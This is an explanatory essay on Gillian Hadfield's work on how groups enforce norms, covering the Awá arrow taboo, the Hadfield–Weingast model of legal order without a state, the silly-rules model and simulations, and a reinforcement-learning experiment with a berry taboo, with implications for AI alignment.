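# Silly rules and normative infrastructure in Gillian Hadfield's approach to AI alignment

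## How can a group enforce rules without a central authority?

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, studies how groups of people keep to shared rules and what an AI system would need to follow them too. She starts from the premise that order in a group depends heavily on its ordinary members, who criticise, mock or shun people for doing what the group treats as wrong. This premise matters for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want, because it changes what there is to align with. "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium," Hadfield says in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* (2024). An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that lasts because nobody gains by departing from it alone. If Hadfield is right, an AI system needs some grasp of how a group makes, enforces and changes its rules, because a developer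 cannot write down the group's values once and install them.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with the arrows of the Awá, Brazilian hunter-gatherers who now live on reservations. According to the 2011 ethnography by González-Ruibal, Hernando and Politis, the source of the example, Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. Each arrow is between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long, to suit its owner's height. The men use only dark feathers. They smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, including the feathers, and then keep the arrows warm in smoke. Smoking may make the shaft harder and straighter, but it does nothing obvious for the feathers. The men also seem to make more arrows than they need. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used 9, and they shot most of their game with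 a shotgun.

One Awá man has unusual arrows, 2.3 metres long with brightly coloured feathers. The Awá reserve such feathers for the headbands and bracelets that women prepare for religious rituals. The other men and women mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the mockery as evidence that the Awá have a rule about arrows, not just a habit. That seems right, though the ethnographers call the arrows "another sign" of the man's estrangement, so the villagers may have had other reasons for keeping their distance.

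Hadfield and her co-authors call the feather rule a silly rule, meaning that following it gives no one else a direct material benefit. Dress codes are a more familiar example. When someone follows an important rule, other people benefit directly, as when a driver keeps to the speed limit and lowers their risk of a crash. "Silly" refers only to material effects. The Awá associate fire and cooking with masculinity and divinity, and they take the smoking seriously. An AI system that learned arrow-making by watching, and kept only the steps that help an arrow fly, might well produce usable arrows that violate the moral code of the people it was supposed to help.

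Mocking the man with the bright feathers is also third-party punishment, in which people penalize a rule-breaker whose violation did them no harm. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner documented this among the Ju/'hoansi of Namibia, who enforce their norms through put-downs, pantomime and complaint, and only rarely through violence. It is not obvious why people punish in this way, since it takes effort and can make enemies, while everyone benefits from an orderly group, including those who never punish.

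### A seller, two buyers and no police

Hadfield and Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford, proposed an answer in a game-theoretic model of law, first published in *What is Law?* (2011) and revised in 2012. They deliberately left the state out of the model. Economists usually define law as the rules that a government enforces, but police officers and judges also have to choose to enforce those rules, and they can take bribes or ignore violations. A theory that begins with a working state therefore assumes much of what it is meant to explain, and it can't be used to determine whether a state is necessary or sufficient for legal order.

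In the model, a seller trades with two buyers, A and B, in every period, without end. Each buyer pays before receiving the goods. The seller occasionally gets a chance to cut a corner with one of the buyers, for example by using a cheaper carrier or thinner packaging. Only that buyer knows the circumstances that determine whether this does harm. A two-day delay could be ruinous for a manufacturer who keeps no stock, while the other buyer would hardly notice it. Each buyer therefore has a private standard of what counts as cheating, which neither the seller nor the other buyer can readily discover.

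No court can fine the seller, and the buyers cannot hire an enforcer. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to buy for one period. Hadfield and Weingast assume that the shortcut loses the seller money only if both buyers boycott. They also assume that neither buyer cares what happens to the other.

Suppose the buyers try the simplest arrangement, in which both boycott the seller whenever either one feels cheated. This fails for two reasons. First, once the seller has cheated A, A cannot recover the loss, and a boycott would only add the loss of a period's trade. The seller knows this and does not believe the threat. Second, even if the seller did believe it, neither B nor the seller can see A's private standard, so B would not know when to join the boycott and the seller would not know which shortcuts to avoid. Announcing "I have been cheated" after the fact does not help, because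 the seller cannot predict what will lead A to say it.

Most earlier models of reputation leave out this second problem by assuming that everyone already agrees on what cheating is. Hadfield and Weingast instead introduce a third party that classifies conduct in public but has no power to punish. When a buyer complains, the third party announces whether the delivery was wrongful, and if it was, both buyers boycott the seller in the next period. Hadfield and Weingast call the third party's system of reasoning a common logic, and their examples range from English common law to village customs as the elders state them. In later work they call the third party a classification institution, a term borrowed from machine learning, where a classifier sorts emails into spam and not spam. The term covers any shared source, formal or informal, that settles which actions a group treats as punishable.

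If this works, the seller avoids whatever is wrong under the common logic, and the three have reached a normative social order, a stable state in which members punish what the classification institution labels wrong and therefore mostly avoid doing it. Hadfield and Weingast define a *legal* order more narrowly. It also needs an identifiable body that can deliberately change the labels, so rules that arose by custom alone do not qualify. The Awá's arrow rules are presumably part of a normative social order but not a legal one.

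B can use the common logic to decide when to boycott, but still needs a reason to give up a period's trade over an injury to A. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, B boycotts to maintain the threat of a boycott, which also protects B. Each buyer keeps a private estimate of how often the common logic agrees with the buyer's own standard, and revises it as new rulings come out. Others can't see this estimate, only what the buyer does. Suppose the seller has wronged A according to the public classification, but B keeps buying. A and the seller conclude that B no longer thinks the common logic is worth supporting. A then has no reason to boycott alone, and the seller, knowing this, goes back to taking shortcuts, including some at B's expense.

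The argument works only if people have some doubt about whether B still backs the arrangement. If they were certain, they would learn nothing new from a boycott, and B could save the money. Other theorists give people a reason to punish by having others punish those who fail to do so, then those who fail to punish *them*, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast reject this partly because each further round requires agreement about who failed to do what, and the buyers have no such agreement to begin with.

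### A worked example

Let the price P be 6 and let the shortcut save the seller c = 3.5, so that the seller earns 2.5 on an honest sale. The discount factor δ measures patience: at 0.9, a sum that arrives next period is worth nine-tenths of the same sum today. A boycott by one buyer then costs the seller 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, which is less than the 3.5 saved, and the seller cheats. A joint boycott costs 4.5, and the seller does not. In general the model needs

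δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c).

For the buyers, let the good be worth V = 10 when the seller delivers it properly and nothing otherwise, and let an undeterred seller cheat a given buyer in a share θ = 20% of periods. The buyer's average profit is then 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2 per period. It pays to keep buying even from a cheat, and a one-period boycott costs the buyer 2. Against this stands the value of deterrence. Write r for the share of the wrongs, as this buyer judges them, that the common logic also condemns. Deterrence saves the buyer r × 0.2 × 10 = 2r in each later period. At a discount factor of 0.9 that stream is worth 18r today, so the boycott pays if r is at least 1/9, or about 11%. The general condition is

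r ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × [(1 − θ)V − P]/(θV).

With a discount factor of 0.5, the same stream is worth only 2r, and r must equal 1, which means the common logic has to match the buyer's own judgment every time. The seller also becomes harder to deter, because a joint boycott now costs the seller 2.5, less than the 3.5 saved by the shortcut. The buyers' willingness to punish would make a difference only if the shortcut saved less. If it saved 2.9, for instance, a boycott would cost the seller 3.1.

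These thresholds assume that each buyer is sure the other will join the boycott. A buyer who suspects that the other may drop out needs a better match than 11% to take the risk. Without that doubt, a patient buyer would help enforce rules that missed eight out of nine of the wrongs that buyer cared about, because the alternative is no deterrence at all. The rules only have to be good enough for each person whose help the group needs to punish violations. But if r is zero, nobody boycotts, so buyers like these would not support a rulebook made up entirely of silly rules.

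### What the classification institution has to be like

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) then ask what kind of institution could persuade both buyers that a boycott is worthwhile. When deciding whether to boycott, a buyer has to consider future disputes that nobody has ruled on yet, some of which only that buyer can foresee. A list of past verdicts is not much use unless the buyer can reason from it to a new case, so the rules need to be general. They also need to be stable, because the buyer gives up trade now in return for protection later, and rules that might change next year offer little protection.

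The institution's reasoning also has to be impersonal, so that the answer does not depend on who applies the rules. So A cannot offer A's own standard as the common one, because B could not reproduce A's reasoning or predict the rulings. It must also be open, because the institution cannot know every buyer's circumstances in advance. The buyer with the unusual warehouse needs a chance to explain why two days' delay was a breach, and the other buyer needs to hear the reasons for the ruling to predict the next one.

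Ambiguity is especially damaging here because the arrangement depends on members seeing each other take part in boycotts. If B fails to boycott because B read the rule differently, A cannot tell whether B misunderstood the rule or abandoned the arrangement. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that a group needs an "authoritative steward", someone whose interpretation of the rules is final. They suspect that groups without a central enforcer can tolerate little uncertainty about the rules.

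Much of this list is familiar from legal philosophy. Lon Fuller argued in 1964 that rules must be general, public, clear and reasonably stable to count as law. Hadfield and Weingast reach the list in a new way, from a model in which buyers want only reliable deliveries and don't care about fairness. Their formal proof covers only part of the list. It shows that a clear and unique classification is enough to support the equilibrium, but not that one is necessary, and they offer the argument for open proceedings as a conjecture.

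The model also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The rules have to benefit everyone who is needed to help punish violations, but they don't have to benefit anyone else. Hadfield and Weingast point out that the common logic could ignore every wrong done to a third buyer, C, if A and B belonged to an elite and C were a peasant whose boycott made no difference.

Medieval Iceland is one of Hadfield and Weingast's main historical cases, which they discuss in *Law without the State* (2012). Between 930 and 1262 Iceland had courts and an elaborate body of law but no state to enforce them. An official called the Law Speaker was the authority on what the law was. *Mightier Than Kings*, an essay by the advocacy group The Advocates, recounts that private parties brought most cases, and that after a killing the victim's kin had to carry out whatever the Althing, the national assembly, decided. The main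 sanctions were compensation and outlawry. Iceland is good evidence that law can work without police, but weaker evidence for the model's account of *why* people punish, because kin who pursue a killer are not disinterested third parties. Outlawry fits that account better, since it worked only if people with no part in the quarrel refused to help the outlaw.

### What the model leaves open

Hadfield and Weingast show that self-interested people could sustain an order of this kind without a central enforcer, not that any actual group does so for the reasons they give. The published version begins with the order already in place. In the 2011 draft, A tries to start one by boycotting for two periods and naming a common logic, in the hope that B will join. Starting an order is harder than keeping one going. With the numbers above and a discount factor of 0.9, a founder who is certain that B will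 follow needs a match of about 23%, and one who gives it even odds needs about 47%. The draft still does not explain where the available logics come from or why A would pick one over another.

*The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order* (2017), a review of two other books in the same tradition, turns this gap into a general objection. It accepts that game theory can show how obedience to law fits with self-interest, but argues that game theory cannot explain how real legal systems emerge or why they take the shapes they do. The criticism applies here with some force, because many different common logics would clear an 11% threshold and the model gives no basis for selecting one of them.

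The number of buyers matters too. With only two, both must boycott for the threat to work, so neither can leave the job to the other. In a village of two hundred, most people could take no part and the penalty would still work. Hadfield and Weingast reply that shirking would still have consequences, because others would notice and lose some confidence in the order. They expect this to be enough where small groups face each violation and one person's absence is conspicuous, but they have not proved it. They also accept that some communities may have no workable common logic, because members' private standards differ too much or because people expect the institution to take bribes. Even a new legal code that everyone would prefer can fail if people are unsure whether their neighbours will follow it or stick to the old norms.

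*Blogging the ARPS*, a 2014 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, argues that the *Microfoundations* article explains legal order well but not the rule of law, which also requires that no official power operate outside the law. England had functioning common-law courts alongside the Star Chamber, and the reviewer would not call that the rule of law. The post also faults Hadfield and Weingast for saying too little about corrupt officials. This seems a fair limit on the theory's scope, because showing that neighbours can enforce rules on each other does not show that they can restrain a government with an army.

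Hadfield and Weingast think the two problems are connected. In *Is Rule of Law an Equilibrium Without Private Ordering?* (2016), they argue that a government that makes and enforces all the rules itself has no built-in reason to keep them general, stable or open, whereas one that needs citizens' help does. In a favourable review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Lisa Austin applied this argument to modern policing. When police can get what they need from telecom and internet companies, they depend less on people's decisions to come forward, which may weaken one of the pressures that keep enforcement lawful.

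The model's most important omission, where silly rules are concerned, is that it leaves out breaches that harm nobody, because the institution judges a delivery only after a buyer has complained of a loss. Yet silly rules might help with a problem that the equilibrium creates. As long as the threat of a boycott works, the seller does not cheat and nobody boycotts, so each buyer goes for long stretches without seeing proof that the other buyer is still willing to punish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their simulations around a version of this uncertainty, in a larger group and with silly rules added.

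## How can silly rules show people whether important rules are enforced?

People see their neighbours react to bad manners much more often than to theft. In a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues posted in 2018 and published in 2019, people treat reactions to small breaches as evidence of what would happen after a serious one. Breaking a silly rule harms nobody, so each silly rule gives group members another chance to see who punishes violations, at little risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that silly rules make a normative system more *legible*, meaning that members can more easily tell whether others still enforce the rules.

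In the interview with Schmidt Sciences, Hadfield gives the example of people on a bus noticing how other passengers respond to language that seems inappropriate. In a 2020 talk, she phrased the question behind this kind of watching as "Are we still playing the game this way, or what?", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*

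### The model

In every period, each member of the group either takes part or quits for a payoff of 0. Those who take part meet in random pairs. A silly rule applies to each meeting with probability d, called the density, and an important rule applies otherwise. One member of the pair, chosen at random, is the victim, and the other is the bystander. A scofflaw from outside the group then either follows the rule or breaks it.

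Every member is permanently either a punisher, who punishes every violation when they are the bystander, or a non-punisher, who never punishes. At each meeting, punishers lose a small amount c by signaling their type, and their partners see the signal. The scofflaw complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. The victim gains 1 from compliance with an important rule and loses 1 from a violation, but gets 0 either way if the rule is silly.

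Nobody in the model ever punishes anyone, because the scofflaw breaks rules only in front of people who will let it pass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest imagining that victims always punish, but that the punishment has no effect unless the bystander joins in. The bystander then plays much the same role as the second buyer in Hadfield and Weingast's joint boycott.

Write θ for the share of punishers. A member is the victim half the time, so the expected gain from an important interaction is ½ × [θ − (1 − θ)], or θ − 0.5. Membership pays if more than half the members are punishers. If 60% are, the gain is 0.1. Punishers must also cover the cost of signalling, and a group has 1/(1 − d) interactions in total for every important one. A punisher's expected payoff per important interaction is therefore

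θ − 0.5 − c/(1 − d).

At a silly-rule density of 0.9, only one interaction in ten involves an important rule. If a punisher loses 0.02 with each signal, they lose about 0.2 over those ten interactions to gain about 0.1, and would do better to quit. If they lose 0.0005 per signal, the total is only 0.005, which is small compared with the gain. Whether the loss per signal is small enough therefore depends on how many silly rules the group already has. At a density of 0.995, even a loss of 0.0005 per signal would cancel the whole gain.

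### Learning who punishes

Members know the rules, the payoffs and the density, but they do not know θ. Each begins with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts of the punishers and non-punishers the member has already met. The member's estimate of θ is α/(α + β), and each new meeting adds 1 to the matching count.

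Suppose a member starts at 30:20, which gives an estimate of 0.60. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 30/51, or 0.59, and it would take eleven in a row to bring it below 0.5. A member who starts at 1.2:0.8 has the same estimate but holds it with much less confidence. Meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.40, and membership no longer seems worthwhile.

Such a member might still stay for a while to learn more. This makes the decision an *optimal stopping problem*, in which someone has to choose when to give up on a gamble that also yields information. In the model, members who leave never come back, because they see nothing new that would change their minds. Members who are too optimistic therefore stay and discover their error, while those who are too pessimistic leave and never do. A group can lose people in this way even if its members' beliefs are right on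 average.

Silly rules reduce what members expect to lose while they stay in a group and watch whether rules are enforced. A member who estimates the share of punishers at 0.40 expects to lose 0.1 per interaction in a group that has only important rules. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, the expected loss is 0.01, plus the loss from signaling if the member is a punisher, and each interaction is just as informative. The extra observations also make members less likely to be misled by bad luck. Suppose 60% of members are punishers. A member who began at 1.2:0.8 has a 40% chance of holding an estimate below 0.5 after one observation, but only about a 17% chance after ten.

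The comparison is fair only if the silly interactions come on top of the important ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ensure this by adjusting γ, the discount factor from one interaction to the next:

γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ).

If γ and the density are both 0.9, γ_d is 0.99. Discounting ten interactions at 0.99 each reduces the value of the future about as much as discounting one at 0.9, as if the group fitted ten interactions into the time one used to take. Proposition 1 in the paper shows that the expected discounted reward from important interactions is then the same at every density.

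This adjustment makes the favourable assumption that etiquette takes no time away from trade. If it did, and the discount factor stayed the same, members would lose nine-tenths of the benefit that the group exists to provide at a density of 0.9.

### When silly rules cost nothing

Proposition 2, which covers the case where signals are free, uses the *value of perfect information*. This is how much better a member would do, on average, if told the true θ at the start. Suppose a member thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4. Staying in either case would average 0 per important interaction. A member who knew θ would stay only if it were 0.6, and would average 0.05. The value of perfect information is the part of this advantage that the member could not have gained by learning from experience.

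According to the proposition, if c = 0, the value of perfect information goes to 0 as d goes to 1. With enough silly rules, members can learn nearly everything they need to know before risking anything.

The proof considers a member who watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions, then either stays or quits for good based on the best estimate. As the density d approaches 1, the number of observations grows without limit, so the estimate converges on the truth. But only a fraction 1 − d of those interactions are important, so the expected number of important ones is √(1 − d), which shrinks to 0. At a density of 0.99, the member watches 10 interactions and expects 0.1 important ones. At 0.9999, the figures are 100 and 0.01. In the limit, this plan does as well as full knowledge, so the best possible plan must too.

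The result depends on signals having no cost. With any positive cost, c/(1 − d) grows without limit as the density approaches 1, and the cost to punishers far exceeds the value of the information. A group with costly signals can therefore have too many silly rules, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulations to study how the costs and benefits balance.

### The simulations

Each simulated group began with 100 members, and the researchers ran 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. They measured time in *timesteps*, during which each member had an average of one important interaction. At a density of 0.9, a timestep contains ten interactions per member. They counted a group as surviving if at least two members remained.

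The first simulation represents a stable group whose members know each other well. Punishers make up 60% of the group, and everyone starts with the confident 30:20 belief. These members learn little from extra observations, and silly rules only add to their costs. When a signal cost 0.02, the groups with the highest density of silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size throughout. As the signal cost fell, denser groups began to survive. The punishers presumably leave first, since non-punishers bear no signal costs, and each departure makes the group less valuable to those who remain. Members do not foresee this, because the researchers have them treat θ as fixed.

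In the second simulation, the share of punishers is still 60%, but members start at 1.2:0.8 because something has shaken their confidence. Silly rules clearly helped these groups but did not fully protect them. When signals reduced members' payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups at a density of 0.9 survived for 250 timesteps. These groups had an average of 50 members left, as roughly half had given up on a group that was worth staying in. At lower densities, the surviving groups lost most of their members before their size stabilized.

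In the third simulation, members start with the same uncertain belief, but the share of punishers has actually fallen to 40%. Members lose 0.1 on average from each important interaction, so they would do better to leave. With signals at 0.0005, most of the dense groups had collapsed after a few timesteps, while groups with fewer silly rules took considerably longer. Dense groups collapse sooner because their members see more interactions in each timestep. Under the Beta distribution, a member who has watched ten interactions still has about a 37% chance of wrongly believing that membership is worthwhile. After a hundred interactions, which take ten timesteps in a group with a density of 0.9, the chance is about 3%.

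Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this faster collapse *adaptability*. The word fits if members have somewhere better to go, as they do here by assumption. It fits less well for a village whose members cannot easily leave, or for a group that could recover if people stayed and started punishing again. Members of the simulated groups cannot repair the order, so they can adapt only by abandoning it.

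The direction of these results follows almost directly from the set-up, because people who get ten observations in the time that others get one will learn faster, whether the observations show enforcement or a lack of it. The simulations also show roughly how large the effect can be and how quickly costs can cancel it, for the few values that the researchers chose. Whether anything similar happens in real groups depends on the assumptions, one of which matters more than the rest.

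### Do people enforce silly and important rules alike?

In the model, anyone who would punish a breach of the dress code would also punish a theft, so a silly interaction is as informative as an important one. Suppose instead that 60% of members enforce the important rules but only 40% enforce the silly ones. If 90% of interactions involve silly rules, a member who pools all observations will estimate enforcement at 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, and will leave a group that is worth staying in. If the percentages are reversed, the estimate is 0.58, and the member stays in a group that offers too little protection. More silly rules make the error worse, because the member grows more confident in the wrong figure. A member could keep separate tallies for the two kinds of rule, but if enforcement of one did not predict enforcement of the other, the silly rules would add no useful information.

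An experiment by Bone, Silva and Raihani (2014), in *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*, suggests that people can enforce important rules without enforcing silly ones. Four people each chose between an investment that benefited everyone and one that paid only themselves, and a fifth person, the observer, could pay five cents to reduce the earnings of any or all of them. The researchers arranged the groups so that selfish investors were sometimes the majority and sometimes the exception. Observers punished 36% of selfish investors in both cases. When generous investors were the exception, observers punished only 1% of them, and never punished one alone. So these observers punished harm and almost entirely ignored harmless deviation from what the others did. The experiment does not quite test silly rules, though, because nobody had told the observers that this unusual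 generosity broke a rule of the group.

*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (Désilets, Brisson and colleagues, 2026) provides more favorable evidence for the model. In the study, 314 adults in Quebec said how they would react to breaches of social norms, such as swearing at a children's daycare. They could do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid the person or make a derogatory remark. They then saw how other people had responded to a *different* set of breaches, and judged the first set again. Among those who had mostly seen gossip, the estimated probability of choosing gossip rose from about 2.6% to 6.0%, compared with a rise of about one percentage point in the other groups. The effects for avoidance and confrontation were smaller and less consistent.

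So people seem to apply what they learn about the enforcement of one norm to other norms. But the shifts were small, the situations were hypothetical, and nearly all the participants were women. Désilets and colleagues also measured what participants would do themselves, whereas members in the model have to predict what others will do.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that people enforce all rules alike. Before seeing anyone else's answers, participants chose to do nothing about 73% of the time, and they did so more often when a breach seemed less inappropriate. If most people overlook minor breaches, seeing someone ignore one is weak evidence of how that person would respond to a serious breach, while seeing someone object to one may be much stronger evidence. The model treats the two observations as equally informative. But people can take a silly rule seriously, as the Awá's reaction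 to the bright feathers shows.

### The other assumptions

The assumption that people have fixed types also fits poorly with how they behave. In *Choosy Moral Punishers*, Clavien, Tanner and colleagues (2012) had Swiss students judge what they believed was a real violin competition. Some heard that the better violinist had mistuned fellow students' instruments before concerts. Future teachers who heard this gave the violinist 37% fewer votes, but future police officers and high-school students hardly changed their votes, although voting was anonymous and free. Many of them mentioned the misconduct and said they had decided to disregard it. These groups may contain different shares of punishers, which the model allows, but Clavien and colleagues think it more likely that people enforce norms in situations that are familiar and relevant to them. Rates of third-party punishment in earlier Western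 studies ranged from 10% to 60%, which they attribute partly to differences in experimental design. If the setting matters that much, how someone responds to a breach of etiquette at a dinner party may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a robbery.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fix each member's type, so they also set aside the question of why anyone punishes at all, which Hadfield and Weingast tried to answer. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, a non-punisher avoids the signalling cost ten times per important interaction instead of once, so silly rules increase the temptation to stop punishing. The researchers cite a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which signalling prevents free-riders from doing better. But members of their own simulated groups can't change type, so the simulations don't test whether this would hold when silly rules multiply the signals.

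The burden of following silly rules is also missing, because only the scofflaw has to comply and the scofflaw is outside the group. In *We're going to live in a world of bots* (2018), an article for the political science blog The Monkey Cage, Hadfield states the condition more fully, saying that silly rules must impose little burden on both those who enforce them and those who follow them. The Awá's arrows are an awkward example by this standard because they take a long time to make.

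Hadfield's main example in that article is the polite sign-off at the end of an email, which lets people judge in low-stakes exchanges whether to rely on each other in high-stakes ones. However, a polite email shows that its writer follows a rule, while the model is about whether bystanders would punish someone who broke it. In the model, compliance shows that the bystander is a punisher, because the scofflaw complies only in that case. In practice, people may be polite from habit, or because software writes their emails. Hadfield discusses X.ai's scheduling assistant, which signed its messages "Amy Ingram" or "Andrew Ingram", and warns that courtesy from such a program reveals little about whether to trust the people in the organisation.

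Members could also get this information without silly rules. In the model, a silly interaction is just a way to learn another member's type with little at stake. If members could reliably tell each other who had stood up to a thief, they would learn the same thing from a rule that matters to them. The argument for silly rules is therefore strongest where serious violations are rare and gossip is unreliable.

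Finally, everyone in the model knows from the first period which actions break the rules. In *Proof Under Reasonable Doubt*, Toribio-Flórez, Saße and Baumert found that third parties consistently punished less when it was unclear whether someone had violated a norm. A member who sees a bystander do nothing may therefore mistake an unsure punisher for a non-punisher. Some silly rules may reduce this uncertainty because violations are easy to see, as with a rule about the colour of a feather. But people first have to learn that the colour matters and how to respond when someone gets it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulated members never have to learn either.

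## Do silly rules help artificial agents learn to enforce useful ones?

Punishing someone takes some skill, because you have to notice what they did, recognise it as a violation, and make the right person feel your disapproval. Game-theoretic models usually treat punishment as a single move that every player already knows how to make. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues instead had artificial agents learn to punish, and to avoid punishment, by trial and error. They found that a pointless food taboo helped the agents learn to avoid a harmful food.

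The agents use reinforcement learning. Each one starts by acting at random and gradually favours the actions that earn it more points. Each has its own neural network and sees only the coloured pixels around it. It can move, turn and fire a beam, but it has no built-in concept of a rule, a violation or a punishment.

### Poisonous berries and a punishing beam

Each population has 12 agents, and eight at a time forage together for 1,000 time steps. The berries come in 24 colours, one of them poisonous, and grow back fast enough that the agents don't have to compete for them. Eating a poisonous berry has no effect for 100 steps, but after that the agent earns 1 point instead of 4 from every berry.

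By then the agent has eaten many other berries, and it can't tell which one harmed it. Researchers call this a *credit-assignment problem*, and people face it too. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of Latin American groups who add ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease, but the cooks generally can't explain the practice except as tradition. If neighbours punish anyone who breaks such a rule, the penalty is immediate, and nobody has to work out what causes the illness.

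In the experiment, an agent that eats a taboo berry becomes *marked*, which means the other agents see it change colour but it can't see the change itself. The mark disappears once another agent hits the marked agent with the beam. The payoffs are as follows.

| Event | Agent that acts | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | – | +4 |
| Eats a berry while poisoned | +1 | – | +1 |
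| Punishes an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Punishes a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

An agent that fired without looking at colours would gain only if more than four in seven of its targets (57%) were marked, so agents benefit from learning what a mark looks like. The environment acts as the classification institution because it determines who is marked, and the agents do all the enforcing. Köster and colleagues compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland.

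Populations of agents were trained under three conditions. In the no-rules condition, no agent is ever marked. In the important-rule condition, the only taboo is on the poisonous berry. The silly-rule condition adds a second taboo, on a harmless berry, and breaking either taboo produces the same mark.

The poison taboo is unusual among important rules because it protects the agent that follows it. A rule against theft requires people to give something up for others, and the experiment includes no such rule. Its agents have to discover what is good for them, which is a different problem from getting selfish agents to cooperate.

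### What the agents learned

The agents learned to avoid the poison in both conditions with rules, but never without rules. Once the early learning was over, the groups with rules also earned more reward in total, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

The agents learned in a consistent order. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer taboo berries. It makes sense that this came last, since an agent has little reason to avoid a taboo berry until others reliably punish it for eating one.

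The silly rule at first led to more violations and punishment, as expected with twice as many forbidden berries. But violations then fell faster than among agents with only one taboo, and the agents with the silly rule eventually ate fewer taboo berries in total and spent less time poisoned.

To raise the group's earnings, the silly rule also had to make up for the 20 points that the group loses with every successful punishment, and for a while it did. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with the silly rule to 15 with only the important rule. The populations with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). Because making ten comparisons increases the likelihood of finding a difference by chance, the researchers also applied a stricter threshold of 0.005, which only the fourth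 and fifth periods met.

The silly-rule agents continued to avoid poison better, but their advantage in earnings did not last. Köster and colleagues suggested in 2020 that these agents may have kept losing earnings by enforcing a useless taboo, or may have avoided poison partly by moving more slowly, which also means eating less.

### Did early punishment make the difference?

Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit of the silly rule to the extra practice it gives agents at punishing. If so, populations that punish more at the start should suffer less poisoning afterwards. Among populations with only the important rule, the correlation between punishment in the first fifth of training and time spent poisoned in the second fifth was −0.79. Among those with the silly rule it was −0.39, which is not statistically significant with 15 populations (p = 0.15). Nearly all the silly-rule populations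 punished a lot early on and were poisoned little later, and this smaller variation makes a correlation harder to detect.

The researchers point out that such correlations are hard to interpret, because everything an agent does in a shared world affects the others. They therefore tested agents one at a time. They took copies from 20 points in training, switched off learning, and put each copy in a room containing only one berry or one marked agent. They measured how long the copy took, up to 30 steps, to eat the berry or fire at the marked agent.

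Agents trained with the silly rule were more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry and quicker to punish the marked agent. The correlation between early punishing and later approach to the poison was −0.86 with the important rule alone and −0.46 with the silly rule added (p = 0.085).

These tests show that the agents had learned something about the berry itself, and were not just avoiding punishment when other agents were nearby. They don't fully rule out that the correlation arose because some populations happened to learn everything faster. The evidence that the silly rule helps is stronger, because the experiment varied only the rules. Giving agents extra marked targets to fire at, without adding a second taboo, would test more directly whether the rule helps through practice.

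### Practice rather than information

The practice explanation depends on punishing being the same skill whichever rule is broken. An agent has to spot a mark, chase the marked agent and aim, whatever that agent ate. To comply, however, it has to recognise each forbidden berry separately, so learning to avoid the harmless taboo berry doesn't teach it which other berry is poisonous. It still benefits from living among agents that have become good at punishing, because they punish it quickly and consistently when it eats the poisonous one.

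A second taboo could reduce the points that untrained agents lose by punishing indiscriminately. For a rough estimate, suppose that an agent has eaten ten berries at random, that all 24 colours are equally common, and that nobody has punished it yet. The chance that it is marked is 1 − (23/24)¹⁰, or about 35%, with one taboo and 1 − (22/24)¹⁰, or about 58%, with two. An untrained agent that fires at it loses about 8 points on average with one taboo and roughly breaks even with two. This may also help explain why, in the 2020 version, populations with the silly rule began by punishing everyone more, including agents that had done nothing wrong.

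In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, silly rules were useful as information. Members already knew how to punish, and they watched others to decide whether the group was worth staying in. Köster and colleagues' agents couldn't leave, and the silly rule helped them learn to enforce rules.

The two explanations also make different predictions. Information about enforcement stays valuable as long as the group might change, and in the 2019 model people could get it even when nobody broke a rule. Practice requires violations, so a silly rule that everyone already obeys would provide none. The value of practice should also shrink as agents master the skill, which fits the temporary rise in earnings.

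One result from 2020 suggests that the silly rule may also have a more lasting benefit. Some populations with only the important rule learned to punish accurately but later went back to firing at unmarked agents, while those with the silly rule did not. Köster and colleagues did not establish why, and noted that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning.

In the same paper they varied the number of players, the number of berry colours and the delay before the poison takes effect. They expected silly rules to help more in crowded worlds, where violators are easier to see and reach, and in worlds where the poison is harder to identify. All three settings had a statistically significant effect on the benefit, which tended to grow as predicted, but not steadily. For example, among groups of six to ten players, it was largest at eight, the size used in the main experiment. The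 practice explanation therefore only partly predicts how the benefit depends on the setting.

### What the experimenters supplied

Köster and colleagues decided in advance what was punishable and gave their agents a "hefty reward" for punishing it. They say they showed only that agents learn faster that punishing is rewarded when they have more chances to try it, not that punishment would evolve. Their agents get almost as much reward from one correct punishment as from four berries, whereas the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model had to give up a period's trade to punish a seller.

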